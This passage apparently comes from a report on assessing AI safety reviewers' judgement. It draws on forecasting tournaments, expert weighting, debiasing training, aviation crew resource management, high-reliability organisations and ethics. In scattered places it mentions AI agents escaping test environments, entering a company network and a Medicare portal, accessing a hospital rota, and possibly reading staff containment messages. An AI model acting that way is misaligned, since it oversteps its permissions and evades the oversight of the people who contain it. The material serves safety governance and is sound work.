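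The project called its top 2% of performers superforecasters and put them into elite teams, as *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* explains. If luck had put them at the top, their results should have fallen back towards the average the next year. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that, two years in a row, they did not. Some of this continued success may be due to the teams rather than the people, because the researchers gave their best forecasters better teammates while testing whether they would stay good.

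Training helped modestly. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that a module lasting less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over an untrained control group in each of four years. A score of 0.21, for example, would fall to between 0.19 and 0.20. The probability training taught people to start from a reference class (how often have things like this happened before?) and to average estimates when they had several. Another version, which Collins describes in *Better forecasting*, taught people to build scenarios by questioning assumptions and thinking through best and worst cases.

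*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyses the data behind the early results on training and teams, using a statistical model that estimates each person's underlying ability, and reaches a different interpretation. That is a reason to treat 6 to 11% as an optimistic estimate. Even so, the training takes only an hour, so a company would need very little improvement to justify it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had developers build a calibration game to train its own staff, as it describes in *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*.

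The tournament is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's earlier claim that long-range political forecasting is close to impossible. They relied on a previous study by Tetlock, in which experts did no better at long-term predictions than untrained newspaper readers. Forecasters in the tournament predicted events within a year or so, and learned how they had done. Their results show that judgement about messy human affairs can be a stable, measurable skill when the predictions are short-term. A company could reasonably expect the same to be true of forecasts about the first few months after a release.

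### Weighting experts by what they get right

An assessor who cannot wait a year can ask about things that have already happened. In the late 1980s, the risk researcher Roger Cooke used this idea to build a method for combining the opinions of several experts. Each expert first answers "seed" questions whose answers the organiser knows but the expert does not. Their scores determine how much their opinions count on the real question.

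The experts usually give three numbers for each seed question: a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over many questions, the truth should fall into the four resulting ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke compares these expected shares p with the observed shares s by summing s × ln(s/p) over the four ranges. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least that badly by chance.

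Consider two experts who each give a range and a middle value for ten seed questions. The first expert's ranges contain all ten answers, five above the middle value and five below, which earns a calibration score of about 0.55. The second expert gives narrow ranges, and three answers fall below them, three fall above, and the other four are split evenly around the middle value. Her score is about 0.002, so she would count for roughly 1/300 as much as the first expert.

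An expert could score well on calibration alone by giving extremely wide ranges. Cooke therefore also scores how informative the answers are, with narrower ranges scoring higher, as Williams and Wilson (2020) explain in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*. The expert's weight depends on the product of the two scores. Experts who fall below a set threshold get a weight of zero, according to *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019).

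Cooke and a colleague compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 45 cases, and Cooke's did better in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they measured success with the same formula that sets the weights, and on the same questions. The result is therefore weak evidence for Cooke's weights. A fairer test sets the weights on some of the questions and measures accuracy on others. Williams and Wilson cite several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives, or only slightly worse, so a company that averages its reviewers' estimates without weighting them probably loses little accuracy.

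Seed questions may be more useful for assessing people than for combining their opinions. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) describes a study in which the facilitator drew the seed questions from past price changes, and experts gave him their answers in confidence so that they would not copy each other. An AI company could draw seed questions from its own archive, such as how many of 200 attacks got past an earlier model's safeguards, or how much that model's score on a dangerous task rose when testers gave it better tools. A reviewer who had not worked on those models and did not remember the results could answer thirty such questions in an afternoon.

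Thirty questions about the same few models would overlap, so they would provide less information than thirty independent questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

### Can training reduce bias?

Forecasting courses teach people to handle probabilities. Other courses try to remove particular errors, above all confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials of such courses among students, with 10,941 participants. The average effect was small, at 0.26 standard deviations, so a typical trained student did better than about 60% of untrained ones. The reviewers rated every trial as having an unclear or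 high risk of bias in its methods, so the true effect may well be smaller.

The most promising courses lead people to make an error and then point it out. In one computer game, the player is an amateur detective searching for a missing neighbour, and gets personal feedback after each level on the biases in their choices. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared two such games, which took about an hour, with half-hour videos on the same biases. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months or more later, while the videos reduced it by about 19% both times. However, these reductions were measured on bias tests, and the participants knew they were being tested.

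*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the lesson carries over to a real decision, using a business case that teachers had modelled on the Challenger launch. Each student leads a motor racing team and must decide whether to race on a cold day. One chart shows engine failures by temperature, with no clear pattern. Another shows the races without failures, and only someone who compares the two sees that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold. Thiokol and NASA failed to make the same comparison in 1986.

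Students were given the case unannounced in an ordinary class at a French business school, with nothing to connect it to the detective game they had signed up to play. Of the 108 students who had not yet played, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had, a relative reduction of 19%. (The abstract first gave 29%, but the journal's current version gives 19%.) Students who had played six or seven weeks earlier still did better than the untrained group, with 63.2% choosing to race.

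The students picked their own training dates, so the groups were not random, and the trained students also scored higher on a short test of careful thinking. When the researchers compared only students who had played within three days before or after the case, the gap was wider, with 48.0% of trained students choosing to race against 72.7% of untrained students. This makes it unlikely that keener students explain the whole effect. The result is encouraging, but nearly three in five trained students in the full sample still chose to race. Among these students, who were all able enough to get into business school, neither grades, admission scores nor the test of careful thinking predicted who would get it right.

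One study of students making up a story about racing cars is weak evidence that bias training improves real decisions. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) found only 12 studies that checked whether an effect lasted at least two weeks. Just one study, probably the racing study judging by its description, tested transfer to realistic decisions outside the training. They judged the evidence insufficient to say that such training substantially helps people in real life.

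*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test on people who do this sort of work. The researchers gave a session of about 40 minutes, which included the racing case, to 71 analysts who assess risks such as pandemics and nuclear accidents for a European government. Confirmation bias fell among the 56 who completed both questionnaires, and the analysts showed less of it than master's students both before and after the training. However, the study had no untrained control group, and the researchers repeated the test the same day, so some of the improvement may come from practice with that kind of question.

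Their most useful finding for an assessor is that most analysts thought they were less biased than the average person, and that how biased they believed they were did not correlate with how biased they actually were. Asking candidates about their own biases is therefore close to useless.

A company can also change how people decide rather than try to change the people. Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, in *Mitigating cognitive bias to improve organizational decisions*, treat these as separate approaches. Kahneman and Klein both liked the premortem, in which a team imagines its plan has already ended in disaster. Everyone takes two minutes to write down why, and a facilitator collects reasons from each person, starting with the leader. Doubters can then say what is wrong with the plan without having to oppose it, which might have made it easier for someone to speak up on the Challenger call. Kahneman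 and Klein give good reasons to expect the premortem to work, but they report no trial of it on high-stakes decisions.

### How well do AI experts predict AI?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and others subject specialists, to forecast long-term risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had answers, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a group of practised amateurs appears to have forecast better than infectious disease modellers on several questions, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*. Subject knowledge alone evidently doesn't make a good forecaster, though 38 questions across four subjects are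 weak evidence about AI in particular.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. If an AI company relies on a single adviser for such a forecast, the answer therefore depends to a large extent on which adviser it chooses. Averaging the forecasts of several people reduces this dependence.

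Averaging forecasts does not remove errors that all the forecasters share. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). At least one side must therefore be very wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some experts believe AI systems that help develop better AI will bring an explosion of capabilities. In 2026 the institute repeated a question from its first survey for the first time, as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes. Comparing the answers can show how much the experts have changed their minds, but not whether they moved in the right direction. Shared errors matter for decisions about releasing models because many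 safety cases rest on the claim that a model cannot yet do something dangerous. If experts underestimate progress, they will keep making that claim after it stops being true.

### No track record for catastrophes

Suppose that one reviewer puts the chance that a release leads to a catastrophe at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. For a company that releases a model every month, this is an enormous disagreement. After 100 releases without a catastrophe, the evidence would favour the more relaxed reviewer by only about 2.5 to 1 (0.999¹⁰⁰ divided by 0.99¹⁰⁰), and both would have Brier scores of almost zero. No practical amount of record-keeping can show which reviewer is better at judging the risk of catastrophe, the most important risk they assess.

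An assessor can only score reviewers on related questions that resolve quickly, such as whether outside researchers will get past the safeguards within 30 days, whether the model will overstep its permissions in more than one session in 10,000, or how many of next month's alerts will turn out to be real. A company can ask enough of these questions to learn something about each reviewer.

It is an assumption that skill at these carries over to rare disasters. Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident on general knowledge, as Morewedge and colleagues note, so calibration in one field does not guarantee it in another. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute says that when its questions about 2030 resolve, it hopes to learn how short-run accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years, and whether the people who do best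 over that span hold different views on long-term existential risks.

For now, an assessor can learn more from a bad forecasting score than from a good one. A reviewer who does well on related questions may still be wrong about catastrophes. But if, across a hundred ordinary questions, only six in ten of the predictions a reviewer makes with 90% confidence come true, nobody should rely on that reviewer's estimate that a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening.

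## Which practical skills matter when a team decides under pressure?

A reviewer with an excellent forecasting record can still sit through a release meeting without mentioning that a key test ran on the wrong version of the model. In that case she lacks a non-technical skill, meaning one of the thinking, social and self-management skills that support technical work. Airlines have taught these skills for more than forty years.

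*Safety at the sharp end* (Flin, O'Connor and Crichton, 2008) describes seven practical skills that matter when a team decides under pressure: situation awareness, decision-making, communication, teamwork, leadership, managing stress and coping with fatigue. The second edition (Flin, Reader and O'Connor, 2026) keeps the same seven.

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on. The psychologist Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. OpenAI's on-call staff perceived the alarm on June 27 and understood part of it, but they do not seem to have projected what the agents might do next.

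Decision-making here covers defining the problem, looking for options, comparing their risks and checking afterwards how the choice worked out. Good calibration improves the estimates used, but someone still has to ask for them. Communication includes checking that the listener has understood, which pilots do by having the listener repeat the message. Teamwork means helping colleagues, noticing when they are overloaded, and settling disagreements. A leader sets priorities, divides up the work and holds the team to its standards. Managing stress and fatigue starts with noticing them in oneself and in others.

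### How airlines came to teach these skills

In December 1978, a United Airlines crew approaching Portland, Oregon, spent so long on a landing gear fault that the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed. Everyone in the cockpit could presumably read a fuel gauge, but according to Human Factors 101's *Non-Technical Skills (“Crew Resource Management”)*, the captain had failed to accept input from the rest of the crew, and they had not been assertive enough.

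NASA held a workshop on such accidents the following year. Its researchers had found that the human errors behind most air crashes were failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. The workshop introduced the term "cockpit resource management" for training crews to make better use of each other. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, by Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, describes the courses that followed. United started the first comprehensive American course in 1981, with help from consultants who trained corporate managers. Pilots, some of whom called the training "charm school", diagnosed their own managerial style, and in many early courses they played games such as ranking the supplies they would need if stranded on the Moon.

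Later courses dealt with actual flying. The training's name changed from "cockpit resource management" to "crew resource management", and in the early 1990s airlines began to include cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics. In 1990 the American regulator started a voluntary scheme that gave airlines more freedom in training pilots if they built crew resource management into technical training and had crews practise whole flights in a simulator.

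Helmreich and colleagues thought people had forgotten that crew training was originally meant to reduce errors. When they asked crews what the training was, a typical answer was that it made people work together better. They proposed teaching it as three lines of defence against error. If a pilot might type a wrong waypoint into the flight computer, a careful briefing can prevent the error, a colleague who checks the entry can catch it, and a crew that keeps watching the aircraft's position can limit the damage. It is also useful to judge a release meeting by whether it catches errors, since a meeting can be friendly and well run without making anyone safer.

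### How NOTECHS rates a pilot

In the 1990s, European aviation authorities wanted airlines to assess these skills as well as teach them. *Development of the NOTECHS (non-technical skills) system for assessing pilots’ CRM skills* (Flin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) describes the system that a group of psychologists and pilots built for this. It had to rate each pilot separately. It also had to work at small airlines whose examiners did not speak English as their first language, so the group avoided psychological jargon.

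NOTECHS has four categories, divided into 15 elements. Each element has behavioural markers, which are observable actions that a trained assessor uses to rate the skill.

| Category | Elements | A marker of good practice | A marker of poor practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-operation | Building the team; considering others; supporting others; solving conflicts | Asks what is right, whoever said it | Competes with colleagues |
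| Leadership and managerial skills | Authority and assertiveness; standards; planning and co-ordination; workload | Argues for own position | Nobody can tell what the person wants |
| Situation awareness | Aircraft systems; outside environment; time | Points out problems that may come up later | Does not ask for updates |
| Decision-making | Diagnosing the problem; generating options; assessing risk and choosing; reviewing the outcome | Asks the crew for options | Does not tell the crew what has been decided |

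Assessors use a five-point scale. *Developing a method for evaluating CRM skills* (O'Connor, Hörmann and colleagues, 2002) defines each grade, for a trial of the system, by the behaviour's effect on safety. "Very poor" behaviour directly endangers the flight, and "poor" behaviour could endanger it in other conditions. "Acceptable" behaviour does no harm but needs improvement. "Good" behaviour makes the flight safer, and "very good" behaviour could serve as an example to other pilots. Guidance from the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, *GM6 ORO.FC.115 Crew resource management (CRM) training*, includes the four categories but lets each airline set its own scale.

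Communication has no category of its own because it is part of all four. The designers also left out coping with stress and fatigue, since an assessor can rarely see it except in extreme cases. Asking pilots about it would not help much, because most of those Helmreich and colleagues surveyed around the world believed they made decisions as well in an emergency as on a normal flight.

Several rules protect pilots from an examiner's personal dislikes. The examiner may rate only observable behaviour, not personality. To fail a pilot, the examiner must have seen the behaviour more than once, point to a technical consequence that made, or could have made, the flight less safe, and explain the rating in writing.

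### Rating a release meeting

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday, and its policy requires safety tests to cover the final version. On Wednesday afternoon Marta, who has authority over the release, chairs the last meeting. Idris, a reviewer, mentions that the sabotage test ran on an eleven-day-old version, and that the model has since had more training in using tools. Marta asks whether this would change the result. Idris says it probably wouldn't, but he can't be sure. Marta replies that the old result was clean and asks whether anybody has evidence that the final model is worse. Nobody does, so she says the release stands, and the meeting moves on to the press announcement.

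An assessor could apply NOTECHS here by replacing "aircraft" with "model". Marta's co-operation is acceptable, since she let Idris speak and asked him a sensible question. Her situation awareness is also acceptable, though she treated Thursday as fixed and did not discuss what to do if a later test went badly.

Her decision-making is poor. She mentioned no option besides releasing on time, although the team could have rerun the test overnight, waited a day, or released the model without its tools. She may have weighed these silently, but an assessor can rate only what she said or did. She also asked for proof of danger, as Thiokol's managers did before the Challenger launch. Her leadership is poor too, because she departed from the company's policy without saying so.

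"Poor" remains the right grade even if the model turns out to be harmless, because the same behaviour could do damage with another model. Because of this behaviour, the company is about to release a model whose final version nobody has tested for sabotage. The assessor can establish this on Wednesday without waiting for an outcome, which is the main advantage of using behavioural markers for AI safety decisions. But Marta should not fail the assessment because of one meeting, and if her company releases a model every month, it may take a while to see whether she behaves this way regularly.

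Idris is harder to rate. His situation awareness is good, because he spotted the old version and said so. On assertiveness, one assessor might call him an honest reporter of his own uncertainty. Another might object that he never said what he wanted the company to do. (Whether he had a duty to press the point against his superior is an ethical question, which NOTECHS does not address.)

### Do assessors agree?

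O'Connor, Hörmann and colleagues tried NOTECHS on 105 instructors from 14 European airlines. After about three hours of training, the instructors watched eight scenes that the researchers had filmed in a Boeing 757 simulator with pilots as actors, and rated the captain and the first officer separately. Two groups of experienced training captains had already rated the same scenes to provide reference ratings.

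The researchers measured agreement with the formula r = 1 − s²/σ², where s² is the variance of the instructors' ratings and σ² is the variance that random ratings would have. r is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the instructors agree no more than random ratings would. Random ratings on a five-point scale have a variance of (5² − 1)/12 = 2. For the four categories, the instructors' variance was on average 76% smaller, or about 0.48, a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. For individual scenes, r ranged from about 0.64 to 0.87, which is respectable after a morning's training. However, r would also be high if every instructor called every pilot "acceptable", so a high r does not by itself show that the instructors could tell good pilots from bad ones.

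Agreement on whether a pilot should pass or fail was either very high or very low. In one scene, the captain, for commercial reasons, talks the first officer into an approach with a tailwind above the legal limit. Of the 102 instructors, 96 agreed with the reference verdict that the captain should fail, but 55 passed the first officer and 47 failed him. Verdicts split this evenly vary about as much as random ones, so r is about zero. The two groups of training captains had also disagreed about the first officer. According to the researchers, it was hard to judge how assertive he could be without making matters worse.

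That first officer was in much the same position as Idris. The instructors could recognise someone applying commercial pressure, but could not agree on how to rate the person who gives in to it. This is a problem for an AI company, which would want to assess whether its reviewers give in to such pressure. The researchers expected longer training to help with such cases, and Flin, Martin and colleagues recommend at least two full days. The trial did not test whether more training would be enough.

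The instructors also rated things they had not seen. In three cases, the reference verdict was that a pilot had shown no decision-making to rate, but only 14 to 22% of the instructors marked decision-making as not observed. Most of the others gave it a grade.

Researchers in Oxford later adapted NOTECHS for operating theatres because they thought surgeons couldn't use aviation methods unchanged. The original rates each pilot, while their version rates the operating team, with separate scores for the surgeons, the anaesthetists and the nurses. Rating a team avoids much of the argument about which member should have spoken up. A company could use team ratings to check whether its release meetings work well, but not to decide whether to make Idris a senior reviewer.

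### Does the training work?

Evaluators usually assess separately whether people like the training, whether it changes their attitudes and knowledge, whether they behave differently afterwards, and whether the organisation has fewer accidents. The evidence that training works gets weaker in that order.

*Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues, 2008) combined 16 evaluations of the training. Participants rated it 4 out of 5 on average, and it had large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. *A Meta-Analysis of the effectiveness of crew resource management training* (O'Dea, O'Connor and Keogh, 2014) covered 20 studies of acute care in hospitals and found large effects on knowledge and behaviour but only a small one on attitudes. It found no good evidence that patients received better care or that the effects lasted. Team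 training in general also seems to help, since Delise et al. (2010) combined 21 studies and found that it was positively related to team effectiveness.

Changes in behaviour are the most relevant of these results, but people often know they are being watched, and a crew that co-ordinates well in a simulator test may not do so on an ordinary flight. Helmreich and colleagues therefore put more trust in observers who sit in on normal flights when the observation has no consequences for the crew. These observers saw improvements when the courses included simulator practice and refreshers. But at some airlines, pilots' acceptance of the basic ideas had slipped several years later even with refreshers. Every airline also had a few pilots who rejected the ideas outright, and extra training had little effect on them.

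Accidents are too rare to show whether an airline's training works. An airline that makes 500,000 flights a year and has one accident per million flights can expect five accidents in ten years. If training halved the rate, it could expect two or three. But an airline whose training did nothing would also have two or fewer about one time in eight, by chance. The airline would probably also change its aircraft and procedures over those ten years, which could affect the accident rate too.

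*An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) examined 238 serious accidents involving US Navy fighters and helicopters between 1997 and 2007. The accident rate did not change significantly over those years. About 69% of the accidents involved at least one failure of the skills the programme covers, compared with 56% in an earlier study of accidents from 1990 to 1996.

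The study can't show whether the training works. The Navy had introduced it in the late 1980s, barely changed it in the decade before the study, and given it to every aviator, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The rate would stay flat whether the training prevented the same number of accidents each year or none at all. The higher share of accidents involving these failures could mean that crews got worse, that other causes became rarer, or that investigators looked harder.

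The Navy's opinion survey is no more informative. About 83% of more than 51,000 responses agreed that the programme was helping performance and safety, but about 85% of answers across the whole survey were favourable, so aviators may tick "agree" whatever the question.

An AI company that trains its release teams can therefore expect them to behave somewhat better for a while, especially if they practise on realistic cases and repeat the training. But it has no good reason to expect proof that the training prevented a disaster.

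### What high-reliability organisations ask of their people

Some organisations do hazardous work with far fewer serious accidents than expected. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley studied several of them, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe drew five principles from this research in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001).

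Preoccupation with failure means treating a small anomaly as a possible sign of something larger. It includes reporting near misses, even one's own mistakes that nobody else would have found. Reluctance to simplify means being slow to apply a familiar label, because an engineer who files an odd message between agents under "known bug" will probably stop looking at it. Sensitivity to operations means that managers find out what is actually happening rather than relying on the plan. OpenAI's leaders lacked that information when they were deciding in July whether to restart the evaluations.

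Commitment to resilience means practising how to recover from errors the team failed to prevent, for example by withdrawing a model that customers already rely on. Deference to expertise means that the senior person hands a decision to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank, and that the expert is willing to make it.

Charles Perrow had already argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that good people and good habits cannot make every system safe. In some systems the parts interact in ways that nobody foresees, and a failure spreads faster than anyone can step in. People on the spot need the freedom to improvise when something unforeseen happens, but the organisation also needs strict central control because there is no time to confer. Perrow thought that an organisation could not have both, and concluded that some accidents in such systems were inevitable. The Berkeley researchers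 answered that aircraft carriers manage both by switching between them. In quiet periods officers give orders in the usual way, but during flight operations authority moves to the people with the relevant experience, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

Scott Sagan tested the two views against the record of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). These forces looked very reliable because they had never started a war by accident, but Sagan found many close calls in the archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm at other bases. The wrong alarm went off in Wisconsin, and pilots in nuclear-armed interceptors prepared to take off, believing war had begun. Someone had to drive out to the runway to stop them. Sagan argued that people conceal such events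 because they fear blame, so an organisation may owe its clean record to luck and never learn how close it came to an accident.

La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had described what these organisations do and had never claimed that these practices were enough to rule out accidents. That is fair, but managers would most like to hear that the practices are enough. The researchers also studied organisations with good records without systematically comparing them with similar ones that had bad records, so they could not show which habits made the difference. Accident inquiries have the opposite problem, since they look almost only at failures.

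The five principles are therefore more useful as a source of questions than as a standard that a company could claim to meet. For example, an assessor could reasonably ask a manager when she last changed her mind because a junior colleague knew more. Sagan's point about concealment also applies to AI companies, which are often the only source on their own incidents.

### From the cockpit to the committee room

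Crew resource management has spread beyond airlines. *Crew resource management*, a review of its use in other industries, lists anaesthesia, air traffic control, merchant shipping, nuclear power, aircraft maintenance and offshore oil. In most of these, a small team watches a physical process that can go wrong within minutes. A release committee, by contrast, may deliberate for days, and much of its discussion takes place in documents and private messages.

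Several of the skills do not depend on speed. In a meeting of any length, Marta could have asked for options and Idris could have said what he wanted. Managing workload and fatigue matters less when a committee can adjourn until the morning, though the launch date may prevent that.

But a committee also needs skills that NOTECHS doesn't cover well because it was designed for cockpits. Members have to notice when the person who ran a test is not in the room, remember what someone conceded earlier in the week, and recognise when they have accepted a slightly weaker result at each release. It is also harder to rate how well a decision-maker maintains standards, because AI companies' policies leave much undefined, whereas an examiner can compare a pilot's actions with detailed written procedures.

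An assessor who only watches the meetings will miss most of the committee's work. But the documents and messages remain, so several assessors could rate the same decision separately, weeks later, and check how far they agree.

An AI company that buys an airline's course and changes the examples will probably be disappointed. Helmreich and colleagues found that even among American airlines, imported courses had less impact than those an airline developed around its own operations and culture. Courses used abroad did much worse, often because their ideas clashed with the pilots' culture. In countries where people show great respect for rank, telling junior pilots to question the captain may achieve little. An AI company would do better to write its markers and exercises from its own incidents and near misses.

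Incident response at an AI company is much closer to the original settings. An alarm goes off at night, each team knows only part of what happened, and an hour's delay may matter. The crew at Portland became absorbed in the landing gear while the fuel ran down. Responders can also fixate on the one fault they can see, as OpenAI's security team may have done in July when it rebuilt the damaged service. A simple precaution from aviation is to have one person stay out of the repair work and keep track of everything else.

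AI incidents differ from aircraft emergencies in two important ways. First, responders can usually halt an evaluation without much disruption, whereas a crew cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to think. Responders should therefore need much less evidence to stop a run than to restart it, and an assessor should look closely at how they handle the restart. Second, AI agents may react to what responders say about them, unlike a faulty landing gear. Agents that have got into a company's network might be able to read the messages in which staff discuss how to contain them, so responders may need to talk over a channel that the agents cannot reach.

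## Which ethical capacities does the work require, and can they be assessed?

Idris told the release meeting that the sabotage test had run on an old version of the model, and let the matter drop. Several different failures would have looked the same to the others in the room, so calling this a lack of integrity doesn't explain much. Idris may not have realised that an untested model could hurt people outside the company. He may have considered those people and decided the risk to them was fair. He may have known he should object but cared more about Marta's good opinion, or he may have meant to object and lost his nerve.

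The psychologist James Rest argued in *Moral Development* (1986) that to act well, a person has to notice that a situation raises a moral issue, judge what would be right, give that priority over other things they want, and carry it through. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another.

A reviewer might read a log in which an agent left its test environment and downloaded a hospital's staff rota, correctly file the incident as a containment fault, and never wonder whether anybody has told the hospital. OpenAI faced a real case of this kind after its agent got into the Medicare portal.

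Judging is harder when every option hurts someone. For example, a new filter might block almost every request for help making a pathogen, but also many questions from hospital laboratories. The reviewer has to decide whether the extra protection justifies that much trouble for the laboratories, and give reasons the laboratories could understand even if they disagreed.

Another reviewer has concluded that a release should wait two weeks. Her friends on the product team have worked weekends to finish it, and she hopes to lead the next review. If she writes "acceptable with monitoring", nobody will know that she thought otherwise. She already understands the issue, so more ethical theory wouldn't help her.

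Carrying a decision through takes persistence and some practical skill. A reviewer who decides to object must find out who can stop the release, put the objection in writing, and repeat it if a senior colleague dismisses it. A sincere reviewer can fail at this by writing too much, choosing a bad time, or sending the objection to the wrong manager.

Muriel Bebeau, a colleague of Rest's, built separate measures of these capacities for dentists. To test whether students noticed ethical issues, she played them recorded conversations with patients and asked them to respond as the dentist. Trained raters then scored which issues they picked up. She later assessed some forty dentists whom a licensing board had disciplined, and fitted their ethics course to the gaps she found. People's scores on the different measures were only weakly related, which supports Rest's view that the capacities are separate.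 An AI company could easily adapt the recorded test, using a release meeting or an incident call in place of the conversation with a patient.

### Conflicts of interest and other people's risk

Rest's model applies to any profession. Safety reviewers have two further difficulties. They usually have a stake in the result, and most of the people at risk never agreed to take that risk.

A reviewer may own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. Evidence suggests that even honest people cannot set such an interest aside, though most think they could. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the accounting in several short cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others imagined that an outside investor had. The first group was on average 30% more likely to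 find that the accounts followed the rules, although nobody paid them to say so.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough to correct for it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

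A reviewer needs to be willing to distrust her own verdict when the evidence is ambiguous. She might write down, before seeing any results, which ones would make her recommend a delay, or ask the company to give the case to someone who owns no shares in it. Concern for reputation can bias judgment, as money can. A researcher who has warned publicly about a model may be too quick to read an ambiguous test as proof that the warning was right.

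The other difficulty is consent. If a release adds one in a million to everyone's chance of dying this year, that is 8,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, many of whom will never use the model. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from hazards that others impose on them for a similar benefit. His figure is rough, but it is a good reason for a reviewer to ask more than whether she would take the risk herself.

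The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. Taken strictly, this right would let anyone veto everyone else's driving, so in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) he allows the exposure if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but nearly everyone benefits from roads. It is debatable whether an AI release meets this condition. A farmer without internet access bears some of the risk of an engineered pandemic and gets little from a better coding assistant, though he may benefit if the same model speeds up the search for a malaria vaccine.

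AI company staff disagree about the size of the risk as well. Thezvi records that the safety researcher Mikita Balesni, while working at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A reviewer therefore can't treat her own tolerance, or that of the people in the room, as the standard. She can say in her advice who bears the risk, who gains, and what someone who rejects the trade-off would object to. An assessor could test this by asking her to state the opposing view, then asking people who hold it whether she got it right. Passing would show that she understands the disagreement, but she might still ignore it when she decides.

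### What the Defining Issues Test measures

The Defining Issues Test, which Rest introduced in the 1970s, is the best-known test of moral judgement. The current version presents five dilemmas. In one, a reporter has learned of a political candidate's old arrest for shoplifting and must decide whether to publish the story. For each dilemma, the test-taker rates the importance of 12 considerations, then ranks the top four.

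Some considerations appeal to personal interests, such as what the story would do for the reporter's career. Others are about keeping to existing rules and roles. The "postconventional" ones appeal to principles one could defend to anyone, such as what voters need for a fair election. A few are included to catch people who choose by wording, and these sound impressive but mean nothing. The score does not depend on what the person thinks the reporter should do.

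The consideration ranked first is worth 4 points, and the next three are worth 3, 2 and 1, but only postconventional considerations count. Someone who ranks postconventional considerations first and third on a dilemma gets 4 + 2 = 6 points out of 10. If she collects 20 points over the five dilemmas, her score is 20/50, or 40%, which is about average for American adults. Doctoral students in moral philosophy and political science averaged about 65% in Rest's data. A newer index also includes how much lower she rates personal-interest considerations than postconventional ones.

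The test weakly predicts conduct. Rest and his colleagues cite a review in which scores had a statistically significant link to 32 of 47 measures of behaviour. The correlation is typically about 0.3, so scores account for roughly 9% of the variation in conduct. If scores and conduct follow a normal distribution, a candidate with an above-average score has about a 60% chance of behaving better than average, compared with 50% for a candidate picked at random.

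One experiment comes fairly close to a reviewer's work. Junior auditors often record fewer hours than they worked, to look efficient, which hides how rushed an audit was. In *Auditor Underreporting of Time and Moral Reasoning* (1992), Lawrence Ponemon gave auditors a laboratory task and compared the time they reported with the time they took. Those with low scores on the Defining Issues Test under-reported more. The experiment measured actual conduct, though in a task where the auditors had very little to lose by being honest.

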